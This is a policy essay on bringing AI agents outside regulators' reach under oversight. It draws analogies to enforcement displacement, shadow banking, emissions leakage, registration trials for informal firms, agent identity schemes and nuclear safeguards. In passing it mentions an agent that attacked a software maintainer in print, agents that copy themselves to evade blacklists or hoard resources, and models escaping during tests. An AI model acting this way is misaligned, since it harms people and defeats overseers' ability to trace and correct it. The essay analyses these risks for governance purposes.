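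For agents outside the enforcement boundary, an overseer has neither inspection records like OSHA's nor local knowledge like that of Gujarat's officials. It can use the models people can download and the attacks victims report to estimate the danger, but it can't tell which operator to visit first.

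## Does strict oversight of some push activity out of reach?

Strict supervision of an AI provider gives some of its users a reason to leave. If they move to downloaded models that nobody supervises, they may cause more harm that the overseer can't see, even as the harm it can see falls. Lando and Shavell argued for concentrating enforcement on a targeted group, assuming that people could not leave it. Friehe and Miceli (2014), in *Focusing Law Enforcement When Offenders Can Choose Location*, drop that assumption and find that concentration then loses much of its advantage.

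### When offenders can move

The model has two places, A and B, at opposite ends of a line, with people spread evenly between them. Everyone chooses whether to obey the law and at which end to act. Travelling the whole length of the line costs t, so t measures how hard it is to move. The police have a fixed budget, so they can make detection more likely at A only by making it less likely at B.

Suppose the fine is $100 and the police start with a 20% chance of catching offenders at each end. They then raise the chance to 30% at A and let it fall to 10% at B, so the expected sanction becomes $20 higher at A. Someone who lives a fraction x of the way from A to B pays t × x to reach A and t × (1 − x) to reach B. A person who will offend in either place therefore chooses B if

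t × (1 − 2x) < $20.

If t is $100, this is true of anyone living more than 40% of the way from A to B, so a fifth of the determined offenders on A's side of the midpoint go to B. If t is $25, four-fifths of them do. Because the threat at B is weaker, some people who used to obey the law also offend there, including some from A's side who now find the trip worthwhile.

Friehe and Miceli conclude that the police should treat both ends equally if an offence does the same harm at both and all sizes of gain are equally common. If an offence does more harm at A, some extra enforcement there is worthwhile even when moving is easy, because offenders who move to B do less harm there. Speeding, for example, is more dangerous on a residential street than in an industrial area. But if moving is easy enough, the police should not put their whole budget into A.

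For AI agents, A could be a supervised provider and B an AI model on the user's own computer. The policing model then supports severity-first only if agents do more harm on the provider's servers than they would elsewhere. But the police in that model can always send officers to B, whereas an overseer that can't find the people running downloaded AI models gains little by sending inspectors to look for them. Treating A and B equally, as the policing model sometimes recommends, may therefore not be possible.

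### Business just outside the boundary

Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, describes a similar pressure in banking. Rules that constrain banks put them at a disadvantage to firms just outside the rules, so business moves to those firms, and banks may follow it outside the rules. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* discusses the problem at length and gives the example of the separate investment vehicles that commercial banks set up before the crisis of 2007. Many supervisors did not realise how much the banks relied on these vehicles.

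An earlier case occurred in Britain in the early 1970s, when "fringe banks" outside the main controls did much of the country's property lending. They collapsed with the property market in late 1973, and the Bank of England organised a rescue of the sounder ones. The Banking Act of 1979 then extended regulation to all banks.

Displacement is not always a failure, however. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a large office development in London, British regulators were relieved that British banks had not. They wanted to protect the banks whose collapse would disrupt the financial system, which didn't require stopping everyone else from making risky loans. An AI overseer can likewise accept that some users will leave for weaker models if its aim is to stop the most capable models from escaping during tests, but not if it wants to reduce the total amount of online fraud.

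Even the narrower aim can fail if the displaced risk returns to the supervised area. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance* argues that trouble among lenders and funds outside the banking rules can still reach banks, for instance through credit the banks have given them. Similarly, an attacker who has switched to a downloaded model can still break into a supervised laboratory.

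### How much mortgage lending moved

Shadow banks are lenders that take no deposits and so fall outside traditional banking regulation. Their share of new American home loans rose from about 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, investigated how much of this growth was due to regulation.

They examined four burdens that fell mainly on traditional banks: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the rights to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over earlier lending, and the closure of a lenient regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Each burden affected some banks, and therefore some counties, more than others. Shadow banks gained the most where local banks were most exposed. In a county whose exposure was one standard deviation higher, shadow banks' share rose by an additional 1.2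 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the burden.

The timing also fits. In the counties most exposed to the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, the shadow banks' share jumped in 2011, the year the office closed. In the counties most exposed to the new treatment of payment rights, the share jumped in 2013, when the Federal Reserve issued the final rule.

These comparisons are good evidence that regulation moved some lending, but they don't show how much of the national increase it caused. To estimate this, Buchak and colleagues built a model of the mortgage market and held either regulation or technology at its 2008 level. In the model, regulation accounted for about 12 of the 20 percentage points and better online lending for about six, with two unexplained. Attributing the whole increase to regulation would overstate its effect by two-thirds.

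Buchak and colleagues also don't assume that the shift did harm. Shadow banks don't fund themselves with government-guaranteed deposits, which may make them safer for the banking system, but they rely heavily on government-backed agencies to buy or guarantee their loans.

Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022) find in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* that shadow banks stepped in to make loans that a lender can easily sell, but had difficulty making loans that a lender must finance itself. Borrowers who needed the second kind had fewer lenders to choose from.

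The share of U.S. financial assets held by institutions without supervision of their financial soundness fell from about 35% between 1980 and the late 1990s to about 25% in 2020, according to *A Macroprudential Perspective on the Regulatory Boundaries of U.S. Financial Assets* (Arseneau, Brang and colleagues, 2022). These figures exclude hedge funds and private equity firms, so the true share is probably higher. Over the same period, banking regulators came to cover a smaller part of the system and securities regulators a larger one. Activity that moves outside one overseer's authority may therefore still fall under another's.

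### Pollution from exempt power plants

Displacement, which environmental economists call leakage, can cancel much of a rule's benefit when customers can easily switch suppliers. *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie, 2007) models an industry in which only some firms pay for their pollution. Suppose there are two firms, each emitting one ton per unit of output. With the costs and demand from one of Fowlie's examples, the first firm makes 25 units and the second 27. If only the first pays $10 a ton, it cuts its output to 18.3 units. The market price rises, so the exempt firm expands to 30.3 units. The first firm's emissions fall by 6.7 tons and the second's rise by 3.3, which cancels half of the reduction.

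If the exempt firm emitted three tons per unit, its emissions would rise by ten tons and total pollution would increase. But if the regulated firm is much dirtier, exempting the cleaner firm can reduce pollution more than regulating both would, because production shifts to the cleaner firm. As in Friehe and Miceli's model, partial enforcement works best when it covers the more harmful activity.

Fowlie then simulated charging power plants in California $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, with plants in neighbouring states exempt. One version of the simulation gave the following results for a year.

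| Plants that pay | Total reduction | Cost per ton avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All plants in the seven states | 21.2 million tons | $28 |
| Californian plants only | 6.8 million tons | $78 |

Californian plants cut their emissions by 17.9 million tons in the second case, but the exempt plants added 11.1 million, a leakage rate of 62%. The rate was 62% to 75% in the versions where large producers could influence prices, and about 100% under perfect competition.

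These simulations cover only existing plants, not the new, cleaner plants that a charge might encourage. Electricity is also an extreme case, because a customer gets the same power whichever plant made it. For European steel, *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* gives an illustrative estimate of 25–30% or much higher.

### Crime that moves and crime that stops

When police focus on one area, crime often does not move to nearby areas. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies of extra policing in small, high-crime places. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the 78 tests in those studies, and neighbouring areas were more likely to share the benefit than to suffer displaced crime. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, which covers 43 studies of larger areas,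 also found that displacement was uncommon.

A much larger experiment in Bogotá gave a different result. In 2016, the city randomly assigned 1,919 street segments to eight months of extra patrols, better services such as lighting and clean-up, both, or neither. On the 756 segments with extra patrols, police time rose from 92 to 169 minutes a day. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) compared crime on the treated streets and on nearly 78,000 other segments within 250 metres.

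Blattman and colleagues estimate that the programme led to 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent crimes across treated and nearby streets combined. Neither figure was statistically significant, but the difference between them was. They suggest that the motive for a theft usually lasts, so a thief who sees a patrol can try another street. Violence often arises from a momentary emotion or opportunity, so an attack that the police prevent may not happen later or elsewhere. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), the final version of the article, repeats this explanation as one possible interpretation.

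The programme may have reduced total harm even if it increased the number of crimes. By these estimates, there were 5.6 extra property crimes for every violent crime prevented, so total harm fell if the average violent crime did more than 5.6 times as much harm as the average property crime.

Earlier studies may have been too small to detect this kind of displacement. The typical study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and some looked for displaced crime only one or two blocks away. In Bogotá, the increase on each nearby street was tiny, but it added up over tens of thousands of streets. This shows that counting crimes on and around a few patrolled corners can miss part of the effect, though the estimates are imprecise and come from one city, so they don't overturn the reviews.

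Blattman and colleagues cite other research that fits the idea that people with lasting motives move. Drug traffickers in Mexico shifted to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased, and drunk drivers in India took other routes to avoid police checkpoints.

People who use AI agents for fraud or intrusion are more like the thieves than like people who get into a fight, because they plan ahead and will still have a motive after an account is closed. A careless operator, such as MJ Rathbun's, causes harm by accident and so has little reason to switch models to escape oversight, though an inconvenient identity check might prompt a switch.

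### When displacement outweighs the benefit

Displacement can cancel some, all or more than all of what a rule achieves:

net reduction in harm = harm removed inside × (1 − m × k).

Here m is the share of the harmful activity that moves outside, and k is the harm that activity does outside divided by the harm it does inside. In Fowlie's two-firm example, m is one half, so total pollution rises if k is greater than two.

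Suppose new checks at an AI provider remove misuse that would have caused $10 million of harm, and half of that misuse moves to open-weight models. If the misuse that moves does 60% as much harm there, the checks still prevent $7 million of harm. If it does two and a half times as much, the checks increase total harm by $2.5 million.

A downloaded model may be weaker and fail at tasks that the provider's model could complete, which lowers k. But it may also lack safeguards, and no provider can cut off an attack under way, which raises k. As open-weight models improve, the first effect will shrink but the second will remain. Checks that are worthwhile this year could therefore do less good next year, even if the same share of people leave.

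The formula also leaves out harmless users. If an identity check drives away thousands of people who only want privacy, their agents do no immediate damage, but the provider can no longer notice when one malfunctions.

### What a user gives up by leaving a provider

OpenClaw also works with local models, so its users may be able to leave a provider with little effort. They would mainly lose capability, since even the best open-weight models lag behind the leading closed ones and need more expensive hardware than most people have at home. That loss hardly matters for simple jobs such as renaming photographs, but it may determine whether a long and difficult intrusion succeeds.

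Leaving a provider can save money, but for someone who uses a model only occasionally, paying a provider may be cheaper than buying suitable hardware. Users who leave also lose the maintenance a provider does for all its customers, and have to maintain the model and fix their own security faults.

Some users may also gain from being supervised. Deposit insurance lets regulated banks raise money more cheaply, which partly makes up for the rules they have to follow. An AI provider could similarly offer customers who verify their identity a more capable model or help after an accident. Customers would lose these benefits if they switched to ungovernable agents, so they would have more reason to stay, even without a new penalty.

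These benefits and drawbacks vary by type of user. A provider cannot govern a large company that runs its own models, as Airbnb does, but the national regulator still can.

Attackers have the strongest reason to leave, because providers' safeguards block the tasks they want done. Yet some pay illegal resellers for access to providers' models, which suggests they find those models more capable or more convenient than open ones. Stricter action against resellers would remove that option and might push more attackers to open models.

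The developers of the most advanced models have the least opportunity to move in this way. A company testing its own unreleased model can't substitute a downloaded one, because it wants to test the unreleased one. It could take the work abroad, and *Border problems* (Goodhart and Lastra, 2010) identifies the boundary between states with different rules as a second porous one. But the company would have to move staff and computing power, and the AI Act would still apply if it wanted to sell the model in the European Union.

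Severity-first therefore causes less displacement when its requirements apply to developers' internal work. Isolating a test from the internet or protecting a model's parameters from theft may raise the price for customers but changes nothing else for them. Identity checks on every customer are much more likely to drive people away. If a provider needs such checks, it can limit them to dangerous abilities such as hacking, so that most users have no new reason to leave.

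### Has oversight driven users to open-weight models?

The spread of open-weight models does not by itself show that oversight is driving people away. The congressional investigation found that American companies chose them for reasons such as cost, which would apply even if providers had no safeguards. Counting every new user as displaced would repeat the mistake of attributing all the growth of shadow banks to regulation. The British National Cyber Security Centre's findings on AI-assisted attacks are more relevant, but they don't include how many of the attackers had previously used a supervised model or why they left.

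If a provider tightens its safeguards and sees less abuse, it can't tell from its own logs whether abusers stopped or moved elsewhere. Its figures will therefore tend to overstate the benefit, just as crime figures from only the patrolled streets would have in Bogotá.

Services that sell access to both closed and open-weight models through one account could provide better evidence. When one provider introduces a new check and its competitors do not, such a service could compare that provider's customers with the competitors' customers over the following weeks. If many more of that provider's customers switched to open-weight models, the check probably caused the difference. The comparison would miss customers who started running models on their own machines, so it would give a lower limit on displacement. It would also need to separate customers whose requests the provider had blocked as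 dangerous from those who disliked the inconvenience, because the first group's departure matters far more.

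## Can outsiders be brought in, and by what means?

An overseer may be able to bring some ungovernable agents under oversight by getting their operators to register. Nobody has run a trial of this with AI agents. The closest experiments concern small businesses that trade without registering, as most firms in most developing countries do. Their owners, like most people who run agents at home, do mostly legal work and stay unregistered because registering would bring them trouble and little benefit.

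### Leaflets, free accountants and inspectors

In 2009, about 72% of the 561,000 businesses in the Brazilian city of Belo Horizonte were unregistered, although the state had combined federal, state and municipal registration into one process that took about a week. De Andrade, Bruhn and McKenzie (2013), in *A Helping Hand or the Long Arm of the Law*, tested ways to get more of them to register.

Surveyors listed more than 10,000 firms without speaking to the owners, because it might be unethical to ask people about their legal status and then send an inspector. The researchers removed firms that appeared on both the municipal and the state register. They then randomly assigned 605 small areas, and then firms within them, to four treatments and a control group of 1,398 firms.

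| What happened to the firm | Firms | Rise officials expected | Actual effect on registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a brochure and a helpline number | 331 | 4 points | None detectable |
| Also offered free registration and a free accountant for a year | 328 | 11 points | About 3 points lower |
| Went on a municipal inspector's list | 577 | 21 points | 2 to 4 points higher |
| Had a neighbour on the inspector's list | 593 | 0 points | None |

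The free offer was worth up to about $2,000, but only one firm accepted it. The offer may even have put owners off by stressing the need for an accountant just as a cheaper status, which required none, became available to more small businesses. Owners also had good reasons to stay unregistered, since registration would have cost them roughly 5% to 25% of their annual income and only 2% reported ever paying a fine for being unregistered.

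Inspectors gave unlicensed firms 30 to 45 days to register before fining and closing them. The inspection list's effect on registration looks small because being on the list often made no difference to whether a firm got a visit. Only 387 of the 577 listed firms were open when the inspectors called, and 47% of control firms reported a municipal inspection in the past year anyway, so being on the list raised the chance of a visit by just 13.5 percentage points. To estimate the effect of a visit itself, de Andrade and colleagues essentially divide the list's effect on registration by its effect on visits. If the list raised registration by 3 points, a visit would raise it by 3 ÷ 0.135, or about 22 points. Their estimates range from 21 to 27 points.

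Even the strongest of these estimates is just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.051). Nearly all the extra registrations were for municipal licences, the only kind the inspectors could enforce, so the firms had probably already registered in some other way. Among AI operators, the nearest equivalent is someone who hosts an agent at home but pays a provider for the model. The trial gives little reason to think that enforcement would bring in operators with no such link to a provider.

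Inspections were cheap for what they achieved. About four extra visits, costing $128 in total, produced one more registration, and a registered firm would pay an estimated $570 a year in tax. That comparison may overstate the benefit, because some of these firms may have been paying tax already. Unlike an AI regulator, the inspectors also had an address for every target, because the surveyors listed only firms in fixed premises and left out street traders.

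### Paying firms to join

De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2012), in *The Demand for, and Consequences of, Formalization among Informal Firms*, paid firms in Sri Lanka to register. They divided 520 firms in Colombo and Kandy into a control group and four groups that received different offers. Information and a refund of the small registration fee had no effect, and only one of the 104 firms in that group registered. Among eligible firms, 17% to 22% registered when offered $88 or $175, and 48% when offered $350. The median firm made about $220 a month.

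Of the 29 firms that turned down $350 to register, 14 could not prove a right to the land they used, which was often government property. Another nine thought registration was not worth it even for that amount. The researchers doubled the offer for those nine, and two accepted.

Registration did not visibly raise most firms' profits. A few did very well, including a sawmill whose owner could now put an official stamp on receipts. Customers needed the stamp to move timber across municipal boundaries, and the owner estimated that he had been losing a quarter of his sales to mills that could provide it. AI operators might likewise register voluntarily if the businesses their agents deal with required registration.

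Benin's government tried to make registration more attractive without paying for it directly, by creating a free legal status that took one day to obtain. *Can Enhancing the Benefits of Formalization Induce Informal Firms to Become Formal* (Benhassine, McKenzie and colleagues, 2016) tested ways of promoting this status to about 3,600 firms. Only 2.3% of the control group registered within two years.

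| Help offered | Rise in registration | Cost per extra registration |
|---|---|---|
| A visit from an adviser | 9.6 points | $1,237 |
| The visit, training and help opening a bank account | 13 points | $2,217 |
| All of these and help in dealings with the tax authority | 16.3 points | $1,678 |

The average firm made a profit of only $79 a month. Registration did not noticeably raise sales or profits, and the published version, *Does Inducing Informal Firms to Formalize Make Sense* (2018), finds that registering these firms cost more than the extra tax they would pay over the next decade. Leaflets alone again had no effect. In these trials only personal visits, inspections or cash made a difference, so an AI regulator that just sent OpenClaw users a cheap notice about registration might have little effect.

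For AI agents, however, the benefit should be measured by harm prevented rather than tax revenue. Spending $2,000 to register an operator would be worthwhile if it prevented more than $2,000 of harm. The amount of harm prevented would depend on which operators sign up.

### Who signs up

Registration tends to attract those who would find the rules easy to follow. In Benin, firms that already resembled registered ones were 3 to 10 percentage points more likely to register than others in the same treatment group. In Sri Lanka, owners who expected to employ 15 or more people, the size at which heavier labour rules begin, were less likely to accept payment to register. None of the trials measured harm to other people, but an operator who uses an agent for fraud has more to lose from registering than any Sri Lankan employer.

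This selection problem can make a scheme look much more successful than it is. Suppose 1,000 unregistered operators include 950 careless ones, who each cause $1,000 of expected harm a year, and 50 fraudsters, who each cause $100,000. If a campaign registers half of the careless operators and one fraudster, it has registered 476 operators, nearly half of the total, but they account for less than 10% of the expected harm.

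The campaign would still let the regulator tell the 475 careless operators about security faults and order them to fix dangerous agents. It would also narrow the search for fraudsters, who would make up 9% of the remaining unregistered operators instead of 5%. That helps only if investigators have some way other than the register to find unregistered operators.

### Several kinds of outsider

In *Thresholds, Informality, and Partitions of Compliance*, Kanbur and Keen (2014) object to treating "the informal sector" as one group. They model a tax that a business owes on its whole income once that income passes a threshold, as with most value added taxes. Businesses in the model respond in five ways, each with a rough equivalent under a rule requiring operators to register any agent that spends more than a set amount.

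| Business in the tax model | Equivalent AI operator | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Too small to owe tax | Runs an agent that spends little | Leave alone |
| Legally shrinks to stay under the threshold | Caps the agent's spending | Usually leave alone |
| Hides, or falsely claims to be under the threshold | Runs a larger agent without registering it | Investigate |
| Registers but understates its income | Registers but understates what the agent does | Audit |
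| Registers and pays in full | Registers accurately | Routine checks |

The first four groups might all count as informal, but only two of them break the law. In one version of the model, raising the threshold slightly leaves the total in these four groups unchanged, but some businesses stop hiding and shrink legally instead. Society gains because businesses just under the threshold can produce more. A regulator that judged itself by the number of unregistered agents would miss this kind of improvement.

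The model also suggests that the threshold should often be higher than a simple calculation implies. Kanbur and Keen start from an earlier formula, which assumes that everyone is honest and nobody changes their behaviour:

threshold = (δ × N + K) ÷ ((δ − 1) × T).

Here δ is the value to society of a dollar of public revenue, N is the authority's cost of dealing with one taxpayer, K is the taxpayer's cost of complying, and T is the tax rate. If δ is 1.2, N is $100, K is $500 and T is 10%, the threshold is $620 ÷ 0.02 = $31,000. Below that level, collecting the tax costs more than it is worth.

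A business that could earn $34,000 would keep only $30,100 after tax and compliance costs, so it would do better to stay just under the $31,000 threshold. If larger businesses declare only half of their income, the authority collects half as much from each, and the same reasoning raises the threshold to $62,000. When businesses can also legally shrink to stay below the threshold, where to set it also depends on how many businesses there are of each size, but Kanbur and Keen think shrinking could well push it higher still.

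For AI, this argues against requiring every hobbyist to register. But tax owed rises with income, whereas a cheap agent can do enormous damage if it has the password to a sensitive system. In the model, a business also can't split into several smaller ones, but an operator could easily replace one agent with ten that each stay under a spending limit. A better trigger for registration would be what an agent can do, such as move other people's money or rent large amounts of computing power.

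Kanbur and Keen also consider businesses that face two separate taxes. Setting the thresholds far apart can be better, even when the taxes are identical, because some businesses will then pay one while avoiding the other. If registering an agent also triggered an audit and compulsory insurance, operators would have three reasons to stay below the threshold. A regulator that mainly wants to know who the operators are could set a low threshold for registration and require audits and insurance only for more dangerous agents.

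### How an agent could carry an identity

Chan and colleagues, whose work on infrastructure for agents appeared earlier, distinguish an identifier for a particular agent from the binding that links the agent to a legal person and from certificates that vouch for its properties. A registration system could combine them as follows:

1. The operator proves their identity to an issuer, such as a model provider or a bank.
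2. The issuer records an identifier for the agent and publishes a cryptographic key. The agent holds a matching secret key.
3. When the agent contacts an online shop, it signs its request with the secret key. The shop checks the signature against the published key and logs the identifier.
4. If the agent causes harm, the shop reports the identifier. The issuer can then look up the operator and cancel the credential.

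The identifier has to stay the same when the agent restarts. The system would help a victim and a provider match their evidence, which took OpenAI and Hugging Face several days in July. It would not have helped in that case, though, because an agent that enters through a security hole does not need to present a credential.

Official work on such systems is at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the proposed project would examine ways to trace an action to an agent's identity and then to the person who gave the agent permission. The project would adapt existing standards such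 as OAuth, which lets people give one program limited access to their account with another. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* says that the NIST project concerns agents in businesses and is meant to produce a practical guide. The project would therefore mainly help overseers track agents whose owners they can already find. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that even the American government has no unified way to identify agents across its own agencies.

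An industry standard called Agent Name Service could reach more outsiders. It builds on the internet's domain name system and the certificates that browsers use to check websites. Eleven organisations supported it when the Linux Foundation (2026) took on the project in November. Anyone who controls a domain name can obtain an ordinary website certificate, so a small operator could join easily. But such a certificate may prove only control of the domain, which a fraudster can also buy, so tracing an agent to a person would still require an identity check.

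### Should lawful agents without owners be let in?

Registration normally links an agent to a person. In a September 2026 essay on his site, Hyperdimensional, AI policy writer Dean Ball considered self-sovereign agents, which have no such person. He thinks they are inevitable, partly because some well-funded people have told him that they intend to release such agents. He opposes a full ban because it would shut these agents out of lawful work and push them towards crime, much as drug prohibition made the drug trade more harmful.

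Ball would instead give every agent a lasting identifier, like a US Social Security number. Agents acting for people would be traceable to those people. Self-sovereign agents would have their own identifiers and could trade if they obeyed the law. Authorities would blacklist criminal agents and freeze their assets. Even law-abiding self-sovereign agents would face limits on buying property or operating physical machinery, such as an internet-connected bulldozer.

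The argument depends on how many agents a ban would prevent. Access to lawful work would make it easier for agents to cover their costs, so more of them could survive. Suppose 100 self-sovereign agents would survive under a ban and 60 of them would commit crimes. If admission let 1,000 survive and only 10% committed crimes, there would be 100 criminal agents, 40 more than under the ban, even though the typical agent would be safer. If only 300 survived and the rate were the same, there would be 30 criminal agents, and Ball would be right. He says he is highly uncertain how many such agents there will be and how much crime they will commit.

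A ban would also affect the people who create and host these agents, many of whom are easier to deter than the agents. The first such agents will probably share a wallet with their developers, as Qu and colleagues expect, so for now an overseer could require the developer to register the agent and take responsibility for it. Ball's proposal matters most for agents whose developers have lost control of them or abandoned them.

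### What registration would cost in privacy

Tying agents to people requires identifying those people, and some have good reasons to stay anonymous. A dissident, for example, might use an agent to publish criticism of a government. Ball wants to preserve anonymous speech, but not anonymous access to large-scale computing or anonymous orders for synthetic DNA. He also suggests a system could confirm that a person is behind a social media account without revealing which person.

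An issuer could keep the operator's name secret from the services an agent visits and disclose it only under a court order. That would stop websites from identifying operators, but not a government that controls the courts or hackers who steal the issuer's records. Limiting identification to dangerous activities exposes fewer people, but it also leaves many agents untraceable, including some like MJ Rathbun, which attacked a software maintainer in a published piece of writing.

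Public trust is another difficulty. In Belo Horizonte, owners who received the brochure or the free offer trusted the government slightly less afterwards. Ball expects a scheme led by the US government would probably fail because Americans distrust federal identification, and suggests that a company or non-profit might build it with government as a partner. A private issuer might be more popular, but the regulator would have to supervise the issuer as well.

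### False and borrowed identities

A valid registration can point to the wrong party. When De Mel and colleagues revisited the 415 firms in Sri Lanka that they had chosen for an offer, they found that 106 were already registered or what they call "quasi-registered". Quasi-registered firms had certificates that did not match the business, for example because they named a relative who no longer ran it or gave a different address. The owners were not necessarily trying to deceive anyone, and the certificates could probably still satisfy a bank.

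People who want to deceive could do the same with agents. An operator could rent a verified person's credential, just as illegal resellers already sell access to providers' models. An attacker who hijacks an exposed OpenClaw installation could act under its owner's identity. The identifier would then lead investigators to someone who was at most careless, and services might have trusted the agent more because it was registered.

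The Sri Lankan researchers guarded against false claims by paying only when the certificate matched the firm's activity and address, and by checking any change. An issuer of agent credentials could likewise make them expire quickly, repeat identity checks and look for sudden changes in an agent's behaviour. Each check makes fraud harder but also makes registration more of a nuisance for honest operators, who were already hard to attract in the trials.

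### Why would an agent with nothing to lose register?

Ball proposes to deter self-sovereign agents by threatening their access to money and markets. He argues that any sufficiently capable agent with a long-term goal may try to keep its money and computing power, because it could not pursue the goal without them. An agent with steady lawful customers would then have a reason to register and behave. A new agent with no money would have much less reason, and it could start again under another identifier if it were blacklisted.

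A deposit would give an agent something to lose. If a fraud brings in $2,000 and the authorities have a 25% chance of catching the agent and seizing its deposit, the deposit must exceed $2,000 ÷ 0.25 = $8,000 to make the fraud unprofitable. An honest agent that earns $200 a week and spends $168 on running costs, the figures from the blog-writing and MiniMax examples, would need 250 weeks to save that much. A deposit large enough to deter fraud could therefore keep out the lawful agents that Ball wants to admit, unless someone lent them the money.

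An agent could also copy itself, keeping one registered copy with a clean record and using unregistered copies for crime. Ball considers tying identity to the underlying model instead, so that enough crimes by one model's agents would get all of its self-sovereign copies blacklisted. An agent could not escape this rule by copying itself, but it might by switching to another model, and MJ Rathbun switched models routinely. The rule would also punish lawful agents for other agents' crimes, which would weaken their reason to obey the law.

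## How have international regimes dealt with those who stayed outside?

No government can order another to sign a treaty, so international agreements have to deal with outsiders. The regimes for ozone, nuclear weapons, shipping and money laundering have done so for decades. All four put some pressure on outsiders, with very different results. In two of them, the violations that most exposed the regime's weaknesses came from countries that had already joined.

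### Refusing to trade with non-members

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits its members to phasing out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community as members, which together accounted for 82% of the world's CFC consumption, according to Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004). The remaining 18% mattered because, as the OECD points out, these chemicals do the same damage wherever they enter the air. Moving a factory from a member to a non-member would therefore have cancelled the whole benefit of closing it.

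The protocol therefore restricted trade with non-members. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had a year to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could no longer export the chemicals to non-members. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-members, so a country that stayed outside could lose foreign customers for its refrigerators as well as its CFCs.

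A non-member could escape these restrictions by showing that it kept to the same limits. Brack reports that negotiators later disagreed about what the restrictions were for. Some had mainly wanted more countries to join, while others had wanted to stop the industry from migrating and saw wider membership as a side effect. The exemption fits the second aim better, because it let a country stay outside as long as its factories did no extra harm.

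The protocol also offered developing countries money to help them switch to other chemicals. It had 170 members by 2000, according to DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000), and achieved universal ratification in 2009, according to the WTO. The trade restrictions probably helped, but their effect is hard to separate from the effects of the money and of the substitutes chemical companies were developing at the same time. DeSombre calls the experience "remarkably particular" in the subtitle, which warns against expecting the same elsewhere. Even so, such restrictions are now among the most common ways environmental treaties deal with outsiders, according to *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023).

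Oversight of members relied heavily on their own reports. In the 1990s, a committee asked for explanations in 16 cases where members had persistently failed to supply data. Four members did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned produced some figures.

Atmospheric measurements, not self-reporting, revealed the protocol's best-known violation. From 2013, emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 rose unexpectedly. Sunyoung Park, Matt Rigby and colleagues traced much of the rise using measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where pollution drifts over from the mainland. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, probably because of new, unreported production, according to Nature Asia. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that this was 40% to 60% of the global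 increase.

China was a member, so the restrictions on non-members did not apply to it. Its authorities had been closing illegal plants for several years, according to The Conversation (2019). *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) found that eastern China's CFC-11 emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019, below the roughly 7,200 before the rise. The timing suggests that exposure led to stricter enforcement, though the measurements show only that emissions fell.

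The scientists needed no cooperation from the factories, because the gas reached instruments in other countries. They still couldn't trace the whole increase, because the monitoring network covers some regions poorly. Chemists can identify CFC-11 in an air sample, but AI agents leave no comparable trace that they all share. A stolen password, for example, looks the same whether a person or an agent took it.

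### Inspecting where the material is

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers and commits every other member not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that members keep their nuclear material out of weapons, can inspect only particular facilities or materials in these three countries, under separate agreements. Other countries restrict nuclear exports to non-members, though they exempted India in 2008. These restrictions may have made the weapons programmes slower and more expensive, but they did not get any of the three to sign.

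Most inspections took place in member states, and for a long time the agency allocated them according to the quantity of nuclear material. It measures material in "significant quantities", such as eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount that might be needed for one bomb. Inspectors therefore made many visits to countries with many reactors and large stocks. They went repeatedly to Germany and Japan, which few people suspected of building weapons, and much less often to Iraq. Countries with little or no material could suspend most of their inspection duties.

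This was a severity-first approach, but it measured severity poorly. Large stocks offer more material to divert, but a government that wants a secret bomb can use material it has never declared. The IAEA checked declared sites for undeclared production but did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in a country, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*.

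Iraq took advantage of that gap. It was a treaty member and accepted inspections, but routine inspections missed its extensive secret weapons programme. Part of the programme was close to the open research sites that the IAEA was already inspecting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). Inspectors uncovered the programme after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, using far wider powers that the UN Security Council had imposed on the country.

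Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's governing bodies reaffirmed that inspectors had the right and the duty to check for undeclared material as well. An overhaul of the inspection system followed in stages (NTI, 2020). One stage was the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but only in countries that accept it.

Under the agency's state-level approach, inspectors look at a country's nuclear activities as a whole, work out how it could obtain material for a bomb, and plan their checks around those routes. For example, two countries might each have one research reactor, but the second might also have a factory that could make parts for enriching uranium. Both would get the same number of visits if inspections were based on declared material, but the state-level approach would give inspectors a reason to look into the factory.

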